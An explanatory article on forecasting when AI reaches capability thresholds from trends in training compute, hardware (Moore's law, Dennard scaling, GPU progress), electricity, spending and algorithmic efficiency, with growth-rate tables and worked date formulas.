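# Moore's law and the forecasting of capability thresholds in machine learning

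## The argument from computing trends to dates

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program called a model acquires its abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Building a model takes a great deal of computation, and many researchers treat the amount as the best available guide to when AI will reach a given level of ability. Their reasoning resembles an extrapolation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They assume that a quantity that has grown steadily will keep growing, and they estimate when it will reach the level of interest. Unlike a forecast of transistor counts, however, this argument uses growth in one quantity, computation, to predict something else, ability, so it needs further premises to connect the two.

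Forecasters use such arguments to put dates on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Laboratories use them too. In *GATE*, an economic model of automation by AI, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) note that the developer Anthropic included the idea of computation adjusted for better methods in its 2023 safety policy. Google DeepMind's researchers review compute-based forecasts in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and conclude that existing forecasts support a broad spectrum of timelines. Legislators are interested because they can write a quantity of computation into law. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider such quantities comparatively easy to observe and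 administer but crude, since the same input can yield different abilities and developers can game the limit. The dates matter mostly for preparation. Governments have only a few years to do work that they would normally spread over decades if the shortest forecasts are right, but the rules they write now may fit systems that nobody ends up building if the longest are right.

### Basic terms

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. *Inference compute* is the computation the finished model uses to work on a task. These totals are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. Because the totals are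 so large, forecasters count in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. An increase from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP is three orders of magnitude.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. A *scaling law* is a formula, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute, its size and its data. In the simplest version the error L falls as a power of the compute C:

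L = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same fraction. If b were 0.05 (an invented value), that fraction would be about 11 per cent, whether compute rose from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

These forecasts often concern *autonomy*, which here mainly means doing long work without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to this by relating the time a task takes a person to how often AI agents complete it. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools, step by step.) Autonomy can also mean formulating and pursuing complex goals independently, as in one of the competing definitions of AGI that Sarma and colleagues list. That is a separate property, since a program could work on an assignment for a week without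 having chosen it.

### The five premises

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The computing power that goes into AI grows exponentially, that is, by a roughly constant factor each year.
2. Better algorithms multiply what each unit of computing power achieves.
3. Ability rises with the product of computing power and algorithmic quality.
4. At some value of that product, a qualitatively new ability appears.
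5. Forecasters can estimate that value beforehand.

Exponential growth makes the extrapolation simple. A developer's training compute equals its spending on computation multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, and if both factors grow exponentially, so does their product. The past growth rates of both factors are documented.

The argument accounts for better algorithms by converting them into an equivalent increase in computation. If a new training method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the computation, its *compute-equivalent gain* is ten. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that gain. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) equivalently defines effective compute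 as the raw computation that would have given equal performance without any algorithmic innovation. Forecasters may also count improvements that developers make to models after the main phase of training, which gives a faster growth rate from the same history.

This reasoning treats a new technique as equivalent to more computing power, which is convenient but not obviously right. Erdil and colleagues, who build their model on effective compute, concede that a single number cannot capture the difference between a technique that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities and one that makes new abilities possible. They still use effective compute as a workable approximation.

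Evidence supports the claim that ability rises with effective compute. Scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes developers' heavy spending on computation to the reliability of the gains. But scaling laws predict a model's error, which is not the same as its ability. Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how the things researchers can measure, such as prediction error and benchmark scores, relate to general intelligence.

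An older dispute illustrates the difficulty of inferring capability from computing trends. The forum post *On AI and Compute* starts from the premise that Capability = Compute × Algorithms. It discusses an analysis which found that leading AI projects had used far more computation than many observers realised. The post's author's first reaction was that AI must therefore be more capable than it looked. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, concluded instead that each unit of computation must have achieved less than people had assumed, since the visible progress was the same as before. Both readings satisfy the equation. Which is correct depends on how precisely anyone can observe capability, which the equation cannot establish.

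Forecasters can also relate computation to ability without using a simple product. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), research computation determines how fast ability improves. The speed equals a productivity term multiplied by research computation raised to a power. If that power is one half, quadrupling the computation only doubles the speed. A forecaster using this model adds up progress over time instead of looking for the moment when a single training run reaches a certain size.

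The claim that a new ability appears at some value of effective compute rests partly on the idea that a finite amount is enough. Davidson openly assumes that some amount of computation would have sufficed to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and that later progress in software merely lowers the amount. If AGI needs a discovery that no amount of computation can replace, no such value exists. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling is sufficient "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

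The other idea is that the ability is new in kind, so that the threshold marks a real boundary. Date forecasts don't need this assumption. In the model of Erdil and colleagues, the share of economic tasks that AI can automate rises gradually with the logarithm of effective compute, and a forecaster may pick any point on the curve. One of Davidson's two markers is AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, a choice he calls "fairly arbitrary". An arbitrary marker is harmless in an economic forecast but is a weaker basis for a safety rule, which is written on the assumption that something changes at the threshold. Davidson also says that his framework cannot predict when an AI system will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, which are among the kinds of abilities that safety rules are meant to catch.

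### The date formula

If all five premises hold, a date follows by division. Write *required compute* for the effective compute at which the forecaster expects the ability to appear. Then:

**years to the threshold = log₁₀(required compute / present effective compute) / growth in orders of magnitude per year**

The numerator is the number of factors of ten left to cover, and the denominator is the number covered per year. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the growth rates of the separate factors add up. In Davidson's version, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software quality, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. Many sources give doubling times instead. A quantity that doubles every D years grows by log₁₀(2)/D, or about 0.3/D, orders of magnitude per year, so a quantity that doubles every year grows tenfold roughly every three years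 and four months.

In a hypothetical example, the largest training run today uses 10²⁰ FLOP, and a forecaster believes that a certain ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow tenfold every two years, or 0.5 orders of magnitude per year. Together they close the gap of six orders of magnitude at a rate of one per year, so the forecaster expects the ability in six years. The largest training run will then use only 10²³ FLOP, but this will be equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods because algorithms will be a thousand times as efficient.

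Errors in the estimates of required compute and of the growth rate affect the forecast differently. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁹ FLOP, the wait grows only from six years to nine, because rapid growth soon makes up the difference. At a quarter of the growth rate, the same error would add twelve years. An error in the growth rate changes the length of the entire wait, so halving the rate turns six years into twelve. The forecast is therefore robust to a poor estimate of required compute only while growth stays fast.

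Davidson divides distance by speed to estimate the time between AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. He estimates the distance at four orders of magnitude and the average speed at half an order per year, which gives eight years. He considers distances from about one to eight orders plausible, which at the same speed gives two to sixteen years. The speed may also change over time. When he models investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, the eight-year estimate rises to about twelve, and when he lets AI automate part of the work, including the research that improves AI, it falls to about five. The division is best understood as a first approximation that a simulation can correct.

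In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the procedure "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He writes that his forecast of AI that can do a researcher's job "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". That is a fair description of the growth rate, but predicting a date also requires knowing what level on the vertical axis corresponds to a researcher's job, which the straight line does not show.

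### A rate that can be measured and a level that cannot

The formula joins two problems, one much harder than the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates the question of how much compute will be available at what time from the question of how it will translate into capabilities. The first is more tractable because compute has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, makes the same division in its guide *grokking bioanchors*. Forecasting whether developers can afford a given amount of computation in a given year means following prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, while the guide calls estimating how much computation the ability needs "significantly trickier".

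The best-known attempt to answer the harder question, and the subject of that guide, is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). ("TAI" is transformative AI, whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution.) She took the human brain as her point of comparison and assigned probabilities to a range of values for the amount of computation needed. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about Davidson's framework, describes this distribution as the "first and most subjective factor", and it may include some probability that no amount of computation would be enough.

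A forecast of compute growth converts a probability distribution over required compute into one over dates. In the invented example, the forecaster puts 20 per cent on a requirement below 10²³ FLOP, 50 per cent below 10²⁶ and 80 per cent below 10²⁹. The remaining 20 per cent covers higher requirements and the possibility that no amount of compute is enough. If compute grows by one order of magnitude per year from 10²⁰ FLOP, the chance that the ability arrives is 20 per cent within three years, 50 per cent within six and 80 per cent within nine. Better data on chips and spending would change these dates, but the percentages would change only if the forecaster revised the estimate of required compute.

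Past data do little to settle whether that view is right. Erdil and colleagues included this problem in an optional part of their model, in which an imaginary planner invests on behalf of the whole economy without knowing how effective compute translates into automation. The planner considers several candidate curves. They coincide up to a certain point, after which the false ones flatten out and the true one continues to full automation. The planner can reject a false curve only after a training run has passed the point where that curve flattens. The researchers chose the curves to have this shape, so the model does not prove that real abilities behave this way. Their choice is sound, though, because the data would already have excluded any curve that departed from the true one earlier.

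The same thing happens in the invented example if a sceptic holds that ability levels off at 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models reach only 10²⁰ FLOP, so the sceptic and the forecaster agree about all of them and will keep agreeing for four years. A mistake about the growth rate would show up in the figures within a year or two.

An alternative is to define the target as a level of ability and measure progress towards it directly. When a commenter on *On AI and Compute* raised that possibility, the post's author replied that a suitable measure would be hard to find, and that machine-learning systems might have no level of capability that corresponds to human-level AI. He preferred computation as a yardstick partly because it is the easiest thing to measure, but that has no bearing on whether anyone can know how much computation is required.

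A forecaster learns something when compute passes an estimated requirement without producing the ability. Suppose that effective compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after six years and the ability has not appeared. The forecaster can rule out every requirement up to that point, and the remaining probabilities rise in proportion. The chance that the requirement lies between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ FLOP rises from 30 to 60 per cent, and the chance that it is higher, or that no amount of compute would be enough, rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The forecaster now has good reason to expect the ability within three years, although the chance that more compute will never produce it has also doubled.

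## Moore's law and the growth of computing power for AI

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, but forecasters often cite it to support the premise that the computing power behind AI will keep growing exponentially. Better chips account for only about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute. Most of the rest comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, so how long the growth can last depends on budgets and electricity as well as chip engineering.

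### What Moore counted

In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research at the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a short article for the magazine *Electronics* about integrated circuits, which are chips that hold many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of making a chip, but beyond some point defects spoil too many chips, so there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year. He projected that it would keep doing so for at least ten years and could reach 65,000 by 1975. In an interview fifty years later he called this "a wild extrapolation".

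In 1975 Moore revised his forecast to annual doubling until about 1980 and doubling every two years after that, which is the rate people usually mean by Moore's law. Another common figure, 18 months, comes from David House, an executive at Intel, which Moore had co-founded. House was talking about chip performance, which rose faster than the number of transistors because each transistor was also becoming faster.

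Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by shrinking transistors, making larger chips and reducing defects. They also used the expected rate to set research targets, so the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Sustaining that rate has become expensive because the cost of the machines that print circuits onto silicon doubles about every four years. Unlike a law of physics, Moore's law holds only while manufacturers find improvements and customers pay for them.

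### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades smaller transistors had a further benefit, which Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974. The electrical power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose a manufacturer divides every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, by k. C falls by a factor of k and V² by a factor of k², while the transistor can switch k times as often, so P falls by a factor of k². The area of the transistor also falls by a factor of k², which leaves the power per square millimetre unchanged. If k is 1.4, the same area holds twice as many transistors, each about 1.4 times as fast, and uses no more electricity.

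This relation broke down in the mid-2000s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size, because the transistors leaked too much current when switched off. Faster switching now produced more heat, so the speed of individual processors levelled off. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put more processors side by side. This did little for programs that must perform one step after another, but it helped AI a great deal because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which many processors can do together. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to compute many points of an image at once, became the standard chips for AI.

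Since then, faster chips have generally needed more power and cost more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied the products of Nvidia, the dominant manufacturer. Nvidia's best data-centre GPU was rated at about 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. The launch price of the best model rose by 22.7 per cent a year.

Growth in the number of transistors has slowed too. In *What's next for computing?*, posted on 22 October 2026, Koomey (2026) wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". He and colleagues at MIT have built a database of processors, and his chart compares the average number of transistors on central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers) from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. He does not quantify the slowdown. Developers do not train large models on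 CPUs, but the slowdown still matters for AI because GPU makers rely on the same manufacturing advances.

### Five quantities and their growth rates

People use the name "Moore's law" for the growth of at least five quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of an AI chip, its price-performance (computation per second per dollar of hardware), the computing power of the largest chip cluster, and the training compute of the largest models. All five have grown exponentially, but at very different rates.

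Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the growth in chip speed by fitting an exponential curve to 102 Nvidia GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and fitted a trend to those that ranked among the ten most powerful when they started operating. Epoch AI tracks individual data centres through satellite images and building permits. It also collects its main growth rates in a dashboard, *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026.

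| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years at that rate | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.41× | 2 years | 32× | Moore's 1975 forecast; Koomey finds that growth is slowing |
| Speed of an AI chip (16-bit arithmetic) | 1.62× | 1.43 years | about 130× | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | about 54× | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 |
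| Computing power of leading clusters | 2.5× | 9 months | about 9,500× | Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025 |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months | about 145,000× | Epoch AI, since August 2024 |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | 5.2 months | about 10 million× | Epoch AI, since 2020 |

Over a decade, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32 (2⁵), while fivefold yearly growth multiplies it by nearly ten million (5¹⁰). If the present trend holds, someone who expects AI to develop at the pace of Moore's law will therefore underestimate a decade's growth in training compute by a factor of about 300,000. Uncertainty about the yearly factor also compounds, so Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval of four to six becomes a range of about one million to 60 million over ten years.

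Growth of this kind has lasted for more than a decade. A language model from September 2010 in Epoch AI's data used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Compute therefore grew about nine billion times in under fifteen years, or 4.7 times a year. This is close to the rate of 4.4 times a year that Epoch AI finds across all the models in its data since 2010. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of about 170 over the same period.

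The most recent figures are less certain. A 2026 Epoch AI summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although fivefold growth would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the middle of that year. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so a larger run may well have taken place.

### How fast chips really improve

Estimates of chip progress vary, mostly because researchers treat one-off improvements differently. In 2018 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, whereas Moore's law would have made them ten times faster. Tenfold growth in five years corresponds to House's doubling time of 18 months, while Moore's own figure of two years would give less than sixfold growth. The claim that GPU performance more than doubles every two years has since become known as Huang's law.

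Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes levels of precision, meaning the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so when older chips at 16 bits are compared with newer ones at 4 bits, part of the measured gain comes from less exact arithmetic. The resulting rate of progress is nearly twice what they find. Lower precision is a real benefit when a model still works well with it, but manufacturers can't keep halving the bits for long, because two more halvings from 4 bits would leave a single bit.

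Their own rate also includes such improvements. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one operation, in 2017. The researchers credit the two changes with roughly a tenfold increase in 16-bit performance. The best GPUs improved by about four orders of magnitude over the 18 years, so these changes account for about one of the four. Without them, the yearly growth factor would have been closer to 1.5.

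Some estimates are lower. Pilz and colleagues cite a general growth rate of 1.38 times a year for AI chips at 16 bits, against 1.6 for the chips in leading clusters. Del Sozzo and colleagues think such general figures are too low, because they give weight to devices that few people use and treat tensor cores separately. Estimates also depend on the starting year. For the hardware behind the largest models, Epoch AI found growth of 1.4 times a year from 2018 but 1.6 from 2017, when tensor cores appeared. A rate between 1.4 and 1.5 seems safer for forecasting, because a higher one assumes that designers will keep finding improvements as large as tensor cores.

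Price-performance is a better guide than speed alone to how much computation a developer can afford, and Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used its trend in their forecasts of machine intelligence. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, with an adjustment for precision. By this measure, price-performance rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Three years of data that include one such transition are a limited basis for a long extrapolation, and Epoch AI uses a lower rate of 35 per cent a year in another analysis.

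### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The computation in a training run is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × length of the run × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI estimated that, for the largest models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the training run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Epoch AI's direct measurement over the same period was higher, at 4.2, because many models lack data on at least one factor. The share of peak speed achieved may have grown by a factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had data on it.

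On a logarithmic scale, additional chips accounted for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for about 33 per cent and faster chips for about 27 per cent.

Cost data support a similar conclusion. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the largest models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and their training compute by a factor of five, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth in compute and better value for 22 per cent. Longer training runs count as spending here, since a developer that occupies its chips for longer pays more for each model. In the clusters studied by Pilz and colleagues, performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, which puts the share of spending slightly lower, at about 70 per cent.

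Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the clusters that supply it grow only 2.5-fold. Much of the difference comes from longer training runs. Company-owned clusters, which train nearly all the largest models, also grew faster than the average, at 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.53 for longer runs and 1.1 for better use of the chips gives about 4.5, which is within Epoch AI's interval for growth in training compute.

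### Limits on chips, electricity and time

Chip makers are limited in how large they can make a chip as well as in how small they can make its transistors. The machines that print circuits can expose only a certain area at a time, and large GPUs have come close to filling it. In response, Nvidia began joining separate pieces of silicon to work as one chip, starting with Blackwell in 2024. Memory is also a constraint, because a chip that must wait for data cannot reach its peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which the best GPUs can fetch data from memory grew by about 30 per cent a year, while their 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 69 per cent.

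Specialised circuits, lower precision and better packaging (the assembly of silicon and memory into one unit) have so far kept chips improving despite slower transistor growth. Packaging has the most room left to improve, since manufacturers can keep adding silicon, but doing so raises cost and power use. Packaging has also been in short supply, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identify it and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025.

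The supply of AI computing power is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, published on 29 October 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

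If the computing power used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and new supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's AI computing power roughly doubles each year. This can't continue indefinitely, but the limit is years away. Epoch AI put the chips delivered by late 2025 at the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Grok 4 used about a quarter of one per cent of that. If the share doubled yearly, it would reach about 8 per cent after five years and 100 per cent after between eight and nine. Competition from users may limit training runs sooner, because by Epoch AI's estimate, demand for running models appeared in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it.

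Pilz and colleagues considered electricity the most serious constraint. In March 2025 the leading cluster was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. Extrapolating from their trends, they calculated that the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. No existing industrial facility uses that much power. They expected developers to respond by spreading a training run over several sites.

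So far electricity has not slowed the growth of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, compared with every year in the earlier data. By November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Extending the trend of Pilz and colleagues from Colossus would have given about 900,000. Planned growth over the next two years is slower, as Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would mean a doubling in about 11 months instead of seven. Other companies may announce larger projects, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, which leaves little time to finish one by then.

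Run length has a more definite limit. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date and must decide when to start training. An earlier start allows more computation but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the value of a run of L years is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI takes hardware to improve 1.35 times a year and algorithms threefold, so g = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.7 years, or 8.6 months. Runs of the largest language models have been lengthening by about 1.4 times a year. On that trend they reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

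If training runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster, but growth would then depend more on increased spending.

### Why spending can stop growing first

The evidence up to 2026 supports the premise of exponential growth. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated trends in computation, electricity and data to 2030 and concluded that every bottleneck it examined could probably be overcome. After 2030 the premise requires stronger assumptions, and the most doubtful is about money.

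Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI, which published these figures on 18 November 2026, estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's quarterly figure equals close to $40 billion a year, and five more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $41 trillion, more than the current annual output of the United States. Growth must therefore slow within a few years, even if AI becomes extremely profitable.

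There are already signs of financial strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than they generate must draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4 per cent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. The share has room to grow, but a few more doublings would make it extraordinary. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, though it could become one later.

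Growth in computing power through engineering is more durable than growth through spending because engineering results accumulate. Once a manufacturer knows how to make a better chip, it can keep making it and improve on it. Developers have to fund their training budgets again every year, and spending adds to growth only if those budgets keep rising. A fall in investors' confidence could stop the increases within a year, even if budgets stayed at a record level. Under Moore's law, the cost of each component fell as the number on a chip rose, so customers could buy a much better computer without spending more. AI developers, by contrast, have to multiply their training budgets to stay on the present trend.

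Forecasts would change greatly if spending levelled off. At fivefold yearly growth, training compute increases a thousandfold in a little over four years. If spending, the length of training runs and chip utilisation stayed constant while price-performance improved by 49 per cent a year, the same increase would take about 17 years. Better algorithms would still add to effective compute during that time.

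Even the 49 per cent might not last. Chip makers fund research from their sales, so a plateau in spending on AI chips could also slow how quickly the chips improve, although new manufacturing techniques take years to develop and some of the benefits of today's spending have yet to arrive. Lower prices could offset part of the loss for a while. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold in late 2025. That comparison favours the TPU, because Google pays its manufacturing partners roughly what the chip costs to make, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Competition could make computation cheaper by reducing that margin, but only until the margin was gone.

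## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. If spending on chips levels off, these savings will supply more of the growth that forecasts depend on, but their rate is much harder to measure than progress in chips. According to Anson Ho's February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, published estimates for language models, including their error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times less computation each year. Experiments suggest that many of the savings appeared only because developers were using more computation. Forecasters multiply the amount of computation by the gains from better methods, but the two may not be independent.

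### What the multiplication assumes

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms. Training compute grew about 300,000-fold over those years, which implies that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 25.

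Multiplying in this way requires the gain to be the same at every scale. Let f(C) be the ability that the old method reaches with compute C. The new method must then reach

ability = f(G × C)

where G, the gain, is a constant. On a chart with ability on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, multiplying by G shifts the whole curve to the left by the same distance. The old and new curves are parallel, and a researcher can measure the distance between them at any height and get the same answer.

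If the new curve is steeper, the distance between the curves grows towards the top of the chart. A method might save half the compute in a small experiment and 98 per cent in a large training run. Both figures would be correct because the gain depends on scale, and a forecaster who applied the small figure to large runs would badly underestimate the gain. The new method may also reach a level that the old one can't reach with any amount of compute, in which case the gain at that level has no finite value.

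### Two ways of measuring progress

The simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a score and track the least computation needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the score of AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet named the object in a photograph within five guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. They trained later designs until each matched that score and counted the FLOP used. GoogleNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. At that rate, the required compute halved every 16 months, whereas Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

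Even this careful measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images but had almost reached its final score after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the models during training often changed a design's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but hardly affected its final score.

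Few researchers can afford to retrain language models in this way, so most rely on published results and fit a statistical model to them. Researchers at Epoch AI did so in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 models. They started from a standard scaling law and added two terms for the quality of methods:

L = E + A/(p × N)ˣ + B/(q × D)ʸ

L is the model's *loss* (its prediction error on text), N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is not fully predictable, and A, B, x and y are fitted constants. The factors p and q represent better methods, which make each parameter and each piece of data more effective. The researchers assumed that both factors grow exponentially with the calendar year. On that assumption, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with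 a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. Over roughly a decade, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

An earlier study of image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), used a similar statistical approach and found a halving time of about nine months. That is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, partly because this approach also captures improvements in the software that runs the chips.

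Loss is a convenient measure but says little about what a model can do, while individual benchmarks are soon too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(compute) + s

where k is the benefit of additional compute and s is the quality of the methods. If s rises by Δs in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δs/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δs and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six.

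The weak point of the calculation is k, which the researchers estimated from model families whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. Only three families had usable data, all from Meta's Llama series. Required compute falls fourfold a year if k is estimated from Llama 2, and twentyfold if it is estimated from Llama 3.1. When k is small, extra compute explains little of the improvement in ability, and the calculation attributes the rest to better methods. Estimating k from all models with known compute gave a reduction of only 2.7-fold a year, but this probably understates progress because the larger models also tended to have better methods.

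As a check, Ho and colleagues also tracked the models trained with the least compute within narrow bands of ability. The compute required fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, depending on the band, with a median of about tenfold. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the same approach to another index of benchmark scores. He found a reduction of 16-fold a year using the median across ability levels and about 60-fold using a weighted average.

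| Estimate | Models and period | Method | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 1.7× (44× in total) | None given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.8× (about 22,000× in total) | 1.8–5.3× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
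| Ho and colleagues | Language models up to 2025 | Cheapest model in a band of ability | 10× (median) | 2–400× (across bands) |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 16–60× | 2–200× (80% interval around an overall guess of 20×) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Language models, February 2026 | Personal judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

The newer estimates are higher, but this doesn't establish that progress has accelerated. The 2024 study measured loss and excluded improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, whereas the later studies used benchmark scores, which reflect some of those improvements. Developers also optimise their models for popular benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Reanalysis with updated data has since widened the 2024 study's interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

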